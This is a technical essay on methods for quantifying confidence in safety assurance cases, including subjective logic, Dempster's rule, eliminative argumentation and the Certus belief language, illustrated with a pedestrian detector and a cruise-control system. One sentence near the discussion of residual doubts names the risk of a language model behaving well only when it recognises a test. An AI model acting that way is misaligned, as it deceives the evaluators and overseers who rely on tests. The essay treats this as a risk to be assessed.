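Reading A of the detector is conjunctive. With full belief in the rules, belief in the parent is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the remaining 0.37 is uncertainty. Suppose some night tests fail and the opinion about night changes to belief of 0.7, disbelief of 0.2 and uncertainty of 0.1. Belief in the parent is still 0.63, but disbelief rises from zero to 0.2. A method with one number per claim would return 0.63 both times, so the failures would not show in the result.

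The direct rule also serves the same purpose as a sideclaim. If the assessor's belief that day and night cover all lighting conditions is only 0.9, belief in the parent falls by 0.063 to 0.567. That 0.063 goes to uncertainty, which is fairer than treating the parent as false whenever the list is incomplete. In reading B, an assessor would leave the reverse rule empty, because a test method that fails to establish a claim has not refuted it.

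### Opinions in subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, adds a fourth number. An opinion is written (b, d, u, a), for belief, disbelief, uncertainty and base rate. The base rate is the probability that an assessor would use with no evidence at all, often 0.5. It determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour when somebody needs a single probability:

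expected probability = b + a × u

An opinion can also come from counting. With r favourable observations, s unfavourable ones and a constant W, usually 2:

b = r ÷ (r + s + W), d = s ÷ (r + s + W), u = W ÷ (r + s + W)

The assessor with five good and five bad reports has an opinion of roughly (0.42, 0.42, 0.17), and the one with no reports has (0, 0, 1). At a base rate of 0.5, both opinions have an expected probability of 0.5. Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of an unknown proportion. More observations make the curve narrower.

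Counting the wrong kind of observation is an easy mistake. Eighteen favourable observations and no unfavourable ones give belief of 0.9. But if each observation is a pedestrian whom the detector found, the curve describes the share of pedestrians the detector finds. The curve's average is 95%, or one miss in 20, while the detector claim allows at most one in 10,000. To support belief of 0.9 in that claim, the 18 observations would have to be something like earlier detectors that passed the same trials and then stayed within the limit on the road.

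Most steps in an argument use one of four operators. Conjunction applies when the parent needs all its subclaims, and disjunction when any one is enough. Fusion combines several opinions about the same claim. Conditional deduction starts from an opinion about a premise and two opinions about the conclusion, one if the premise is true and one if it is false. It returns an overall opinion about the conclusion. The two conditional opinions are a more detailed version of the direct and reverse rules.

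### An opinion for every node and an operator for every link

Earlier methods based on subjective logic covered only parts of an argument. One of them, which fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes as part of a modelling tool, bases an opinion on the number of defeaters ruled out, such as 15 of 29. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns an opinion to every goal, item of evidence and assumption, and an operator to every link.

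At each step, the assessor first combines the supports with conjunction, disjunction or fusion, then applies conditional deduction once to reach the parent claim, which represents doubt about the inference itself. An earlier method from Yuan and colleagues has similar templates, but Herd and colleagues criticise it for assuming that the way a claim is split up adds no uncertainty.

An assessor can carry an assumption up the argument as a condition, so that the result reads "the goal holds, given the assumption". The assessor can instead remove the condition by deduction, but must then mark the assumption as used so that nobody discounts for it again further up.

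Their worked example has a top claim that needs two subclaims. The first, that a hazard has been dealt with, has two lines of support, but only one has any evidence, with an opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1). The second rests on two safety measures, either of which would be enough, with opinions of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). On every link, a true premise gives 0.95 belief in the conclusion and 0.05 uncertainty, while a false premise gives complete disbelief.

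| Stage | Operators | Resulting opinion |
|---|---|---|
| First item of evidence to its claim | Deduction | (0.86, 0, 0.14) |
| That claim and the blank one to the first subclaim | Fusion, deduction | (0.82, 0, 0.18) |
| Second item of evidence to its claim | Deduction | (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) |
| Third item of evidence to its claim | Deduction | (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) |
| Those two claims to the second subclaim | Disjunction, deduction | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) |
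| Both subclaims to the top claim | Conjunction, deduction | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

The second item of evidence gives a belief of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Disjunction then combines 0.76 and 0.57 into 0.90, and the link reduces this to 0.85. A summary table in the paper swaps the labels "disjunction" and "fusion", but the calculation follows the text.

Most of the disbelief in the evidence does not reach the top claim. The third item of evidence has disbelief of 0.3, but its safety measure has an alternative, so the subclaim above it has disbelief of only 0.05. The blank branch, planned as a second line of support for the first subclaim, has no effect on the top claim's value, because fusing an opinion with total ignorance leaves the opinion unchanged, so a reviewer has to look at the branch itself to see that it is empty.

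Even with perfect evidence everywhere, the top claim only reaches (0.86, 0, 0.14), because each path passes through three links at 0.95. On a path with ten such links, belief could not exceed 0.60. Bloomfield and Rushby's product rule has the same problem of decline with depth, but here the lost belief becomes uncertainty.

Herd and colleagues also vary their opinion about an assumption attached to the top claim. They label one of the three cases "full uncertainty" but give it disbelief of 1 and uncertainty of 0, a confusion that opinions are meant to prevent. The mistake is only in the label, but it suggests that people will need practice to keep disbelief and uncertainty apart.

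### Why the rules disagree about the detector

The two detector opinions, (0.9, 0, 0.1) and (0.7, 0, 0.3), lead to different results under different rules:

| Rule | Reading | Belief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, or disjunction | B | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Cumulative fusion | B | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Averaging fusion | B | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Conjunctive argument in Dempster-Shafer theory | A | 0.63 | 0.37 |
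| Conjunction in subjective logic, base rates of 0.5 | A | 0.74 | 0.26 |

In reading B, Dempster's rule multiplies the two uncertainties, as if the claim remained open only when both test methods had failed to settle it. Cumulative fusion adds up observations. Belief of 0.9 corresponds to 18 favourable observations and belief of 0.7 to about 4.7. These total 22.7, which gives a combined belief of 22.7 ÷ 24.7, or 0.92. Reaching the 0.97 that Dempster's rule gives would take almost 65 favourable observations. Fusion is the more natural choice if both methods sample the same kind of performance, and Dempster's rule if each is a separate proof that either works or doesn't.

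In reading A, both theories start from the product, 0.63. The rest includes 0.27 for "good by day, unknown at night" and 0.07 for the reverse. Dempster-Shafer theory leaves all of this as uncertainty. Subjective logic uses the base rates to move part of it into belief:

b = b₁b₂ + [(1 − a₁)a₂b₁u₂ + a₁(1 − a₂)u₁b₂] ÷ (1 − a₁a₂)

With base rates of 0.5, a third of the 0.34 moves to belief, raising it to 0.74. This is higher than the belief of 0.70 in the night-time subclaim, even though the parent claim can be true only if that subclaim is true.

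The oddity comes from reading b on its own. The operator is designed to get the expected probabilities right. These are 0.95 for day and 0.85 for night, and their product, 0.81, is also the expected probability of the combined opinion. Anyone who quotes only the belief component as "the confidence" can still be more confident in the whole than in one of its necessary parts. The result also depends on a base rate that nobody has tested. The base rate used here gives a detector about which nothing is known an even chance of meeting a limit of 1 in 10,000, which is generous. Base rates of 0.1 would lower the combined belief to 0.66.

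### Sources that conflict or overlap

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule concerns how it handles conflicting evidence. In an example from Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion, while each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The rule discards everything they disagree about, so the combined result is 100% belief in a tumour.

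A similar result can occur when a claim can only be true or false. If one source has complete belief in the detector claim and another has disbelief of 0.99 and uncertainty of 0.01, Dempster's rule returns complete belief. So once a developer gives one test report a belief of 1, contrary evidence with disbelief below 1 can't lower the combined belief in the claim.

Less extreme inputs also show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose that the track trials still support the claim at 0.9 but the recordings now count against it, with disbelief of 0.7:

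| Rule | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Cumulative fusion | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Yager's variant | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

With the first two rules, the assessor seems to have a fairly well-supported claim with little left to find out. Yager's variant shows that the evidence conflicts. This warning is more useful for a safety claim, because the next step should be to find out why the two methods disagree. Defenders can fairly reply that this framework at least makes conflict visible, and that an assessor can report how large it is before discarding it. *Uncertainty Elicitation and Propagation in GSN Models of Assurance Cases* presents a model that handles both incomplete and conflicting information, with a short case study.

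The number of rival rules is itself an objection to the theory, and Bloomfield and Rushby take it as a sign that users have not settled how to apply the theory. The specialists Le Hégarat-Mascle, André and Reynaud partly agree. In *On the interest of having different combination rules*, they compared several rules and found none systematically better than the others, so they let the rules compete and combined the resulting decisions. That may suit image analysis or other tasks where the right answers eventually become known, but an assurance case rarely offers a way to check which rule was right.

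Combining opinions is also difficult when they are not independent. Herd and colleagues call two opinions independent if the information behind them does not overlap, and concede that in practice it often does, for example when several metrics use the same dataset or AI model. Entering the same track-trial report twice adds no new information, but Dempster's rule raises belief from 0.90 to 0.99 and cumulative fusion raises it to 0.95.

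Two rules for overlapping evidence, averaging fusion and the "cautious" rule, which Le Hégarat-Mascle and colleagues discuss, leave the duplicated report at 0.90. For the two original test methods, the cautious rule gives 0.90, the same as the maximum rule for probabilities whose dependence is unknown. Averaging fusion gives 0.85, so adding a second favourable method would make the assessor less confident than the trials alone would. Neither rule represents partial overlap, which is the usual case. Herd and colleagues suggest that future work should represent shared sources explicitly. Shared instructions would have to count as sources too, because two teams that label separate images using the same faulty guide would still meet the definition of independence.

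### Three assessments in one calculation

Bloomfield and Rushby criticize these methods mainly for checking whether the argument is logically sound, weighing objections to it, and measuring its strength all at once. Assurance 2.0 keeps these tasks separate, whereas Cyra and Górski allow counterarguments in the finished case and use the formula to balance them against the supporting evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that theories of evidence are plausible for judging how a test result bears on a claim, but think them a poor model for the reasoning higher up in the argument, which is a matter of logic.

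The Toulouse group's paper *Uncertainty Elicitation and Propagation in GSN Models of Assurance Cases* argues that justifying any propagation formula requires a logical account of the links, which the direct and reverse rules supply. This answers the charge that the formulas are arbitrary, but not the rest of the criticism, because an assessor can give a direct rule a belief of 0.6 and carry on, where an Assurance 2.0 reviewer would stop and ask why the inference is so weak.

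The drawback of this separation is that Assurance 2.0 offers no value to calculate until someone has resolved every serious objection, while engineers often need to know how a half-finished case stands and what to test next. Opinions can describe such a case, including its failed tests and empty branches. They are better suited to assessing unfinished cases than to making a final decision, when a disbelief of 0.05 in the top claim should prompt someone to find out what went wrong.

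Precision is a problem for all numerical versions. Herd and colleagues' method needs two conditional opinions for every link, and where data are missing, these come from experts' verbal judgements. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions*, also from the Toulouse group, acknowledges that the numbers are often a "naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs" and outlines a version without numbers. Idmessaoud and colleagues develop the qualitative version alongside their numerical method.

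Hafver and colleagues use only the three marks described earlier: true, uncertain and false. A leaf counts as true or false only if the evidence is consistent, its interpretation uncontroversial, its source trustworthy and its method sound, or if the leaf is an assumption that someone can reliably control. If a sideclaim is uncertain or false, the parent becomes uncertain, whatever the values of its subclaims. In their example, an AI tool finds cracks in images as well as experts do, but nobody knows whether experts would find more by inspecting the structure in person. The claim that the tool matches a physical inspection is therefore uncertain.

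Hafver and colleagues accept this strictness because they think no argument with remaining uncertainties should pass. They have not yet tried the method on real cases. A case with hundreds of leaves would probably have at least one uncertain leaf, which would usually make the top claim uncertain too. The result would not show whether that uncertainty was trivial or fatal to the argument.

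## Counting doubts and weighing counter-evidence

Most of the rules so far build belief in a claim from the evidence for it, but Eliminative Argumentation (EA) starts from the reasons the claim might be false. In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) argue that confidence grows as people identify and eliminate these reasons. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

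*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces the reasoning behind EA, called eliminative induction, to Francis Bacon. In 1620 Bacon objected to basing general rules on lists of favourable instances. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later illustrated eliminative induction with Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Bees returned to a source of sugar on a blue card, so von Frisch varied its shape, smell and other features to test whether one of these explained their return. Each variation ruled out a rival explanation, which repeating the original test could not have done.

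### Three kinds of defeater

EA sorts defeaters by what they attack:

| Type | What it attacks | Example for the detector | What might eliminate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | Unless the detector misses people half hidden by parked cars | Trials with half-hidden dummies |
| Undermining | An item of evidence | But the labellers overlooked the same dark-clothed figures as the detector | A second set of labels made with thermal cameras |
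| Undercutting | An inference rule | Unless dusk and tunnel entrances count as neither day nor night | Tests in those conditions |

Writers can split a defeater into more specific ones, or attack it with a counter-argument that has its own evidence. GSN diagrams show a defeated defeater with a cross through it. A defeater that nobody eliminates stays in the diagram as a residual doubt.

Someone can always raise another doubt, so the search for doubts has to stop somewhere. In EA, a branch can end at an inference rule that is true by definition, or where the writer judges that "positing a new doubt seems unproductive", though a reviewer may disagree with that judgement.

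### A score that counts doubts

Goodenough and colleagues grade a claim with a score they call a Baconian probability, written i|n, where n is the number of doubts identified and i is the number eliminated. If the team eliminates two of the three doubts in the table, the detector claim scores 2|3. (One sentence in Diemert's dissertation defines i as the number of doubts that remain, but the example after it uses i for the number eliminated.) The score is not a fraction, so 2|4 does not mean the claim has a 50% chance of being true. Nor is 2|4 equal to 1|2, because it leaves two doubts open and 1|2 leaves one.

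Cohen, who devised the notation, used it for ranks. In his scheme, scientists in a field agree on a list of tests, ordered by how likely each is to expose a false hypothesis, and each test includes all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes test 4 is therefore better supported than one that gets no further than test 3, but the ranks don't measure how much better, since the step from 3 to 4 may be far larger than the step from 1 to 2. Graydon points out that such ranks cannot be added or averaged, just as adding a runner's second place to a fourth place does not give the runner's combined time.

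EA drops the fixed list, the order and the inclusion of earlier tests, and just counts eliminated defeaters. Without those conditions, even the ranking can be wrong. Graydon gives the example of a claim that software meets a safety requirement, supported by a test report. One defeater is that the testers ran the wrong version of the software, and another is that random memory errors corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Eliminating either one gives 1|2, though a reviewer would much rather eliminate the first.

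Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, present eliminating doubts as a justified basis for confidence, and that idea does not depend on the score. They also knew that defeaters differ in importance. According to Graydon, they answered that developers would leave out trivial defeaters and that readers should look mainly at how many doubts remain. But honest analysts can still divide up the same doubt differently. In one of Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's own examples, a gap in test coverage gives a score of 1|2 or 3|4 depending on which units of the program the analyst counts, although one doubt remains either way. Graydon found no study showing that defeaters are usually similar enough for counting to work, and recommends renaming the score.

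The score also falls when a team identifies a new doubt. Suppose an engineer realises that oncoming headlights might dazzle the detector's camera. The score drops from 2|3 to 2|4, although the detector is the same and the team now knows what to test next. Lower confidence may be right, since the team was too confident before it thought of headlights. But comparing teams by score is a problem, because a careless team that never thinks of headlights keeps its 2|3. A manager who rewards good scores therefore also rewards teams for not looking for doubts.

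### From counts to belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*, turn the counts into a beta distribution, the same kind of curve that represents an opinion in subjective logic. One of the curve's two settings, α, is the number of doubts eliminated, and the other, β, is the number remaining. Uncertainty is the width of the curve, measured between the two points where its direction of bending changes:

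uncertainty = 2 ÷ (α + β − 2) × √[(α − 1)(β − 1) ÷ (α + β − 3)]

The formula does not apply when either setting is 1. A tool from fortiss uses this method. In the fortiss example, 15 of 29 defeaters are ruled out, so α is 15, β is 14 and uncertainty is 0.196. Splitting the other 0.804 in the ratio 15 to 14 would give belief of 0.416 and disbelief of 0.388. Users enter counts only for the lowest claims, and the tool calculates the rest as weighted sums. The weights apply to claims, so two defeaters of the same claim count equally.

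Duan and colleagues regard 8 doubts eliminated out of 10 as better than 4 out of 5, because the analysts found and removed more of them. That is reasonable if the doubts are distinct. But if an analyst splits each of the 29 defeaters into two narrower ones, the count becomes 30 of 58 and uncertainty falls to 0.135 without any new evidence. The method also treats every remaining doubt as a reason to disbelieve the claim. If nobody has looked into the headlights yet, for example, that doubt belongs under uncertainty instead.

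### Rules for defeaters in a calculation

An assessor who finds a defeater partly credible needs a finer measure than a count. Diemert rates both claims and defeaters on a scale of belief that runs from rejection to certainty, with complete uncertainty in the middle. The midpoint matters because it separates a claim that has only lost its support from one that a valid defeater has shown to be false.

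In 2024 Diemert and colleagues published twelve rules for any numerical method that handles defeaters. The dissertation keeps eleven:

- A credible defeater lowers belief in the claim it challenges.
- Assessors can split a defeater into narrower ones, weight it by importance, mark it visibly once they have resolved it, and give it a belief value if it remains.
- Resolving a defeater never lowers belief in the claim, and the claim can reach full belief only when all its defeaters are resolved.
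- More belief in a defeater never raises belief in the claim, and less belief never lowers it.
- More belief in a rebuttal never raises belief in the defeater it answers, and less belief never lowers it.

The twelfth rule covered adding a defeater that nobody finds credible. Diemert later decided that this was the same case as resolving a defeater. The rules mostly specify the direction in which belief moves, and the amount depends on the method.

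To try them out, Diemert extended the Bayesian-network method of Hobbs and Lloyd. Each defeater has a link weight w, like any other support, and a belief value d. For a claim with one defeater, the result is:

belief in the claim = belief from its supports × (1 − w × d)

Suppose belief in the detector's night-time claim is 0.7, and an assessor gives the headlight defeater a belief of 0.2 and full weight. Belief in the claim falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and returns to 0.7 if tests eliminate the defeater. If nobody assesses the defeater, Diemert recommends treating it as certainly true, which reduces belief in the claim to zero. A more practical default of 0.5 would give 0.35. The assessor must also check that the original 0.7 did not already allow for headlights, or the same doubt will count twice.

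Diemert's worked example shows how easy it is to choose the wrong setting. The top claim is that an adaptive cruise control system, when switched off, does not make a car less safe. A hardware interlock blocks the system's signals, and the defeater is that the interlock could fail. An analysis of possible failures rebuts the defeater, with a belief value of 0.60. Diemert considers such an analysis insufficient on its own, and so sets the leakage to 0.5. In a NoisyOR step, however, leakage is belief that the rebuttal succeeds even without the evidence. The setting therefore lowers belief in the defeater from 0.40 to 0.20, and full belief in the analysis would reduce it to zero.

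If even a perfect analysis could go only halfway towards eliminating the defeater, which seems closer to the stated intention, belief in the defeater would be 0.70. Belief in the top claim would then fall from the published 0.67, which is moderate belief, to 0.49, which is almost complete uncertainty. Diemert warns that the settings are hard to use because they require keeping several negations in mind.

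In 2025 Herd, Kelly, Diemert and colleagues formally defined defeaters in subjective logic. Their method propagates belief, disbelief and uncertainty through an argument that contains defeaters. A defeater that nobody has investigated can leave a claim uncertain, and one supported by strong evidence can increase disbelief in it.

### What a dismissed doubt is worth

Methods also differ over what should happen once a defeater turns out to be mostly unfounded. Diemert distinguishes three interpretations. In the eliminative interpretation, which is closest to EA, dismissing a defeater counts in the claim's favour. In the deductive interpretation, dismissing a defeater only stops it from counting against the claim. In the strict interpretation, even a weak defeater defeats the claim unless it is completely resolved.

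One example shows how all three differ. Suppose the night-time claim has slight support, which Certus calls "low" belief. Its only defeater is that the testers ran the wrong version of the software, but their records make this very unlikely, so belief in the defeater is "very opposed". Certus has a ready-made rule that places these levels on a scale from −4 (reject) to +4 (certain), with "low" at +1 and "very opposed" at −3, and takes a kind of average.

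| Interpretation | Calculation | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminative | Reverse the defeater's −3 to +3, then average: (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2 | High |
| Deductive | Subtract nothing, because the defeater is not credible: 1 − 0 = 1 | Low |
| Strict | The defeater is not fully rejected, so the claim fails: −4 | Reject |

The evidence is identical in every row. If the team then finds the last missing record and rejects the defeater completely, the strict result changes from "reject" to "low", while the other two stay the same.

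The eliminative result is hard to defend here. Checking the software version removed one reason the tests might be misleading, but the tests are still weak. Under the same rule, a claim with no support and a single rejected defeater would be rated "certain". Diemert warns that writers must therefore also support their claims directly. The rule also gives writers a reason to invent absurd doubts and dismiss them. A claim that has survived a determined search for flaws does deserve more belief than one nobody has challenged, but how much more should depend on the quality of the search, which the number of dismissed doubts does not measure.

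The deductive interpretation matches how people usually treat a refuted objection. Its weakness is that a defeater has no effect until belief in it rises above the middle of the scale, so a "certain" claim stays certain even when assessors are only slightly sceptical of a defeater. This breaks Diemert's own rule that full belief requires every defeater to be resolved. Diemert acknowledges that this cut-off ignores some remaining possibility of a problem, but found no obviously better one. The strict interpretation avoids this weakness, but few real cases would pass because engineers can rarely eliminate a doubt completely.

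### A doubt that nobody can remove or ignore

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate nothing until reviewers have defeated every defeater or accepted it as negligible. One example they give is the doubt that a system designed to tolerate two faults could have a third during a mission. Assessors judge such a doubt by its likelihood and consequences. They also consider how many similar doubts there are, since hundreds of minor warnings from a code-checking tool are more worrying than tens. Diemert regards imperfection as a fact of engineering and lets a partly credible defeater lower belief in the claim.

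The two positions differ on serious doubts that can't be fully removed. Suppose the detector might miss people who look unlike anyone in its test images. More tests can reduce this doubt but not remove it, because every test uses people whom somebody thought to include. Suppose also that assessors think there is a 10% chance that this raises the miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The doubt is then not negligible, because even if everything else in the argument is right, they should expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 misses per 10,000 pedestrians, nearly eleven times the limit.

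Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, the assessors get no number and the developer has to change something, which is a good outcome if a change is available. For example, the car could brake for any object in its path, whether or not it recognises a person, which might have saved Elaine Herzberg. But if some doubt remains after every affordable change, the developer can only abandon the system or call the doubt negligible, and a deadline makes the second option tempting. Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier report was more lenient. It allowed assessors to judge a residual risk "acceptable or unavoidable", provided that they did so consciously and recorded it. However, an unavoidable risk can still be large, and the possibility that a language model behaves well only when it recognises a test may be one such risk.

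In Diemert's method, if belief in the detector claim would otherwise be 0.97, the defeater lowers it to 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.873. A slightly weaker set of track trials could produce the same figure. More trials would fix that weakness but would not resolve the defeater. The link weight measures how much the defeater reduces belief in the claim, not how many people a failure would hurt. The diagram still shows the defeater, but a manager who sees only the top value will not know about it.

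Bloomfield and Rushby's method also gives 0.873 if the accepted doubt is assigned a value of 0.9, but it requires somebody to take responsibility for the doubt before any number is calculated. For a decision to release the car, this order is safer, because the decision depends on this one doubt. However, their stricter wording leaves no honest way to describe a risk that people accept even though it is not small. A report could describe such a risk by stating separately that belief is 0.97 if unfamiliar-looking people cause no problem, and that there is a 10% chance that they do. Diemert's industrial experience also suggests that decision-makers need to see the doubts themselves. In at least one project, the nature of the doubts raised while preparing an EA case delayed the deployment of a high-risk piece of infrastructure.

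## Certus and Socrates, a language and an editor for belief in arguments

Certus replaces the numbers and fixed formulas of most other methods with verbal levels of belief and short programs that a reviewer can read. Diemert and Weber introduced the language in *Certus* (2025), and Diemert extended it in the 2026 dissertation.

Certus is meant to address common complaints about numerical methods. Nobody can easily explain why a confidence of 0.93 is enough and 0.92 is not. Two experts who would argue over 0.62 and 0.71 might agree on "moderate". Fixed formulas also cannot easily express some ordinary reasoning, such as "rely on this branch only if we are fairly sure of that one".

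### Fuzzy sets

A fuzzy set gives every value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. In an ordinary set, a value is either in or out, so if "high" belief meant the values from 0.6 to 0.8, then 0.59 would be as much outside the set as 0.1. Lotfi Zadeh, the critic of Dempster's rule, developed fuzzy sets in the 1960s to represent vague words such as "tall".

In Diemert and Weber's version of "high", the values from 0.6 to 0.8 have full membership and form the core of the set. Membership slopes down to zero at 0.5 and 0.9, so 0.52 is barely in the set, 0.55 is half in it and 0.59 is almost completely in it. A degree of membership measures how well "high" describes a value and is not a probability. If an assessor's belief is exactly 0.85, its membership is 0.5, so "high" describes it moderately well.

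When an assessor chooses "high", the whole set represents the belief, so the assessor does not have to pick a point in this range. Diemert and Weber write of five ready-made levels but list seven: zero, very low, low, medium, high, very high and certain. "Zero" and "certain" contain only the values 0 and 1, respectively. Users can define other sets, as long as each has some value with full membership and only one peak or plateau.

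### Assigning levels and writing rules

The assessor first gives each leaf a level, with a line such as `E1 is high`. Each parent claim then needs a rule, which can copy the level of one support or use a "cases" expression:

```
C0 is cases
    C1 >= high and C2 >= high -> high,
    C1 >= med and C2 >= med -> med,
    otherwise low
```

Here C0 is the parent claim, and C1 and C2 are its subclaims. The program tries the conditions from top to bottom and uses the first one that is true. If belief in the subclaims is "very high" and "high", belief in the parent is "high". Swapping the first two conditions would change the result to "medium", because belief in both subclaims is also at least "medium". The last line ensures that every combination has a result, but the result may not be sensible; for example, this rule returns "low" even if belief in both subclaims is zero.

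A rule can refer only to nodes directly below the claim. An assessor can assign a level to a claim partway up the argument, which Diemert and Weber call "shorting". They discourage it because the calculation then leaves out everything below that claim.

To compare two fuzzy sets, Certus needs to put them in order. It uses a formula from Ronald Yager:

F(A) = ∫₀¹ M(A_α) dα

A_α contains the values whose membership in set A is at least α, and M is their mean. In effect, the formula cuts the shape into horizontal slices, finds the middle of each slice and averages the results. Every slice of "high" has its middle at 0.7, so the whole set is positioned there. Yager's formula can put oddly shaped sets in the wrong order, which is one reason sets are restricted to a single peak. An example in the dissertation breaks this restriction by joining a set centred on 0.5 to another centred on −0.5. Certus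 should reject the joined set as an error.

Writers can name a rule and reuse it as an operator. One operator, "invert", turns high belief in a defeater into low belief in the claim it challenges. But such an operator takes a fixed number of inputs, so it stops working when someone adds a subclaim. Macros adapt to whatever supports a step has. MIN returns the lowest level among the supports, MAX the highest, and FUSE a kind of average. In 2025 only FUSE was a macro, although writers could already use minimum and maximum in their rules.

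### The pedestrian detector under MIN and FUSE

On the 2025 scale, suppose the detector's two supports have the levels "very high" (for 0.9) and "high" (for 0.7). FUSE gives the seven levels scores from 0 for "zero" to 6 for "certain", averages the scores and rounds down. The supports score 5 and 4, which average 4.5, so the result is 4, or "high". MIN also gives "high". The macros differ when the supports are further apart:

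| Supports | MIN | FUSE | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high, high | High | High | Very high |
| Very high, low | Low | Medium | Very high |
| Certain, zero | Zero | Medium | Certain |

In reading A, where the detector must work both by day and at night, MIN is the better choice. FUSE would give medium belief in the detector even if the assessor were certain that it works by day and had no confidence that it works at night. In reading B, where either test method is enough, the maximum fits best. FUSE gives "high" there, so adding the favourable road recordings would leave the assessor less confident than the track trials alone would.

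Diemert describes MIN as the most pessimistic valuation. But for probabilities, MIN is the most optimistic valuation possible in reading A, where the smaller of the two values is the upper limit.

### From seven levels to nine

The 2025 scale ran from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning no confidence that a claim is true. The dissertation replaces it with one from −1 to +1, which puts complete uncertainty at 0 and leaves room below it for disbelief:

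| Level | Full membership | Partial membership extends to | Score in FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | −1 | None | −4 |
| Very opposed | −1 to −0.8 | −0.7 | −3 |
| Opposed | −0.8 to −0.5 | −0.9 and −0.4 | −2 |
| Skeptical | −0.5 to −0.2 | −0.6 and −0.1 | −1 |
| Uncertain | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.3 and 0.3 | 0 |
| Low | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.6 | +1 |
| High | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.9 | +2 |
| Very high | 0.8 to 1 | 0.7 | +3 |
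| Certain | 1 | None | +4 |

The scale comes from possibility theory, which gives each claim a possibility and a necessity. Possibility measures how compatible the claim is with the evidence, from 0 (ruled out) to 1 (its truth would be no surprise). Necessity measures how certain the evidence makes the claim, and equals one minus the possibility that the claim is false. An assessor who knows nothing about the claim gives it a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.

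Diemert places the two measures end to end on a scale from −1 to +1. From −1 to 0, possibility rises from 0 to 1 while necessity stays at 0. From 0 to +1, necessity rises from 0 to 1 while possibility stays at 1. The printed conversion formula is reversed for negative values, so it gives a belief of −0.9 a possibility of 0.9, when the diagram implies 0.1. The mistake does not affect the results, because the rules work directly on the scale.

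Possibility theory also justifies MIN. There, the necessity that two claims are both true is the smaller of their necessities, so doubts about separate claims do not accumulate. That assumption is harder to accept when each doubt is about a different thing that could go wrong.

The change of scale also changed what the words mean. In later tests, Diemert treats probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 as comparable to "very opposed", "uncertain" and "very high". A probability of 0.7, which was in the middle of "high" on the old scale, then corresponds to about 0.4 on the new one, which is "low". With "very high" and "low" as inputs, MIN now gives "low" for the detector and FUSE gives "high".

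### What FUSE calculates

In the dissertation, FUSE averages the scores in the table and rounds towards zero, and the published software uses the same formula. Two supports at "high" therefore give "high", whereas Dempster's rule would combine two independent beliefs of 0.7 into 0.91. FUSE has no masses or measure of conflict either, so the project's website, also called *Certus*, is wrong to describe it as "evidence fusion (Dempster-Shafer style)".

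One worked example in the dissertation does not follow the rounding rule. The average belief in a defeater is −2.5, which should become −2 ("opposed"), but Diemert rounds it to −3 ("very opposed"). This makes the doubt look weaker than it should.

FUSE has a version for each of the three interpretations of defeaters. The default is the deductive version, which adds the scores of the supporting claims, subtracts the scores of any credible defeaters and divides by the number of supporting claims. With one certain supporting claim and one certain defeater, the result is (4 − 4) ÷ 1 = 0, or "uncertain". With four certain supporting claims and the same defeater, it is (16 − 4) ÷ 4 = 3, or "very high".

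This is a serious weakness in a default, because belief in a claim stays very high even when everyone accepts as true a defeater that should refute it. The strict version would reject the claim in both cases. A writer could also add a condition to the rule to handle any defeater that refutes the claim on its own.

### The cruise-control example

Diemert and Weber demonstrated the language on the argument about a switched-off adaptive cruise control system. The argument's top claim has two subclaims, that the system will not request braking or engine torque and that such requests are the only ways it could affect the car. The second subclaim works like a sideclaim about completeness.

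In the 2025 version, engineers inspected the source code to check that the software makes no such requests. The rule for that claim allows at most "high" belief, however good the inspection was, because Diemert and Weber did not think inspection alone could justify more. The rule for the top claim gives more weight to the branch about requests. The top claim takes that branch's level if belief in the other branch is at least "high", and the lower of the two levels otherwise.

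They compared the result with an earlier Bayesian-network assessment of the same argument, after translating that assessment's numerical inputs into words, such as 0.6 into "medium". The network had given 0.39, which they considered consistent with the Certus result but perhaps a little low. This is a weak test, because each word covers a range of numbers and they did not state in advance how large a difference would count as disagreement.

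The dissertation uses a revised version with the nine levels:

| Node | How it gets its level | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of how the hardware interlock can fail | Assigned | Certain |
| The interlock blocks the system's signals | Same as the analysis, up to "high" | High |
| Source code inspection | Assigned | Very high |
| The software makes no requests | Same as the inspection, up to "low" | Low |
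| No request for braking or torque reaches the car | FUSE: (2 + 1) ÷ 2, rounded to 1 | Low |
| Defeater: the system affects the car in some unintended way | Assigned | Low |
| Braking and torque are the only routes | Defeater inverted, up to "uncertain" | Skeptical |
| The system does not make the car less safe | Weighted rule | Skeptical |

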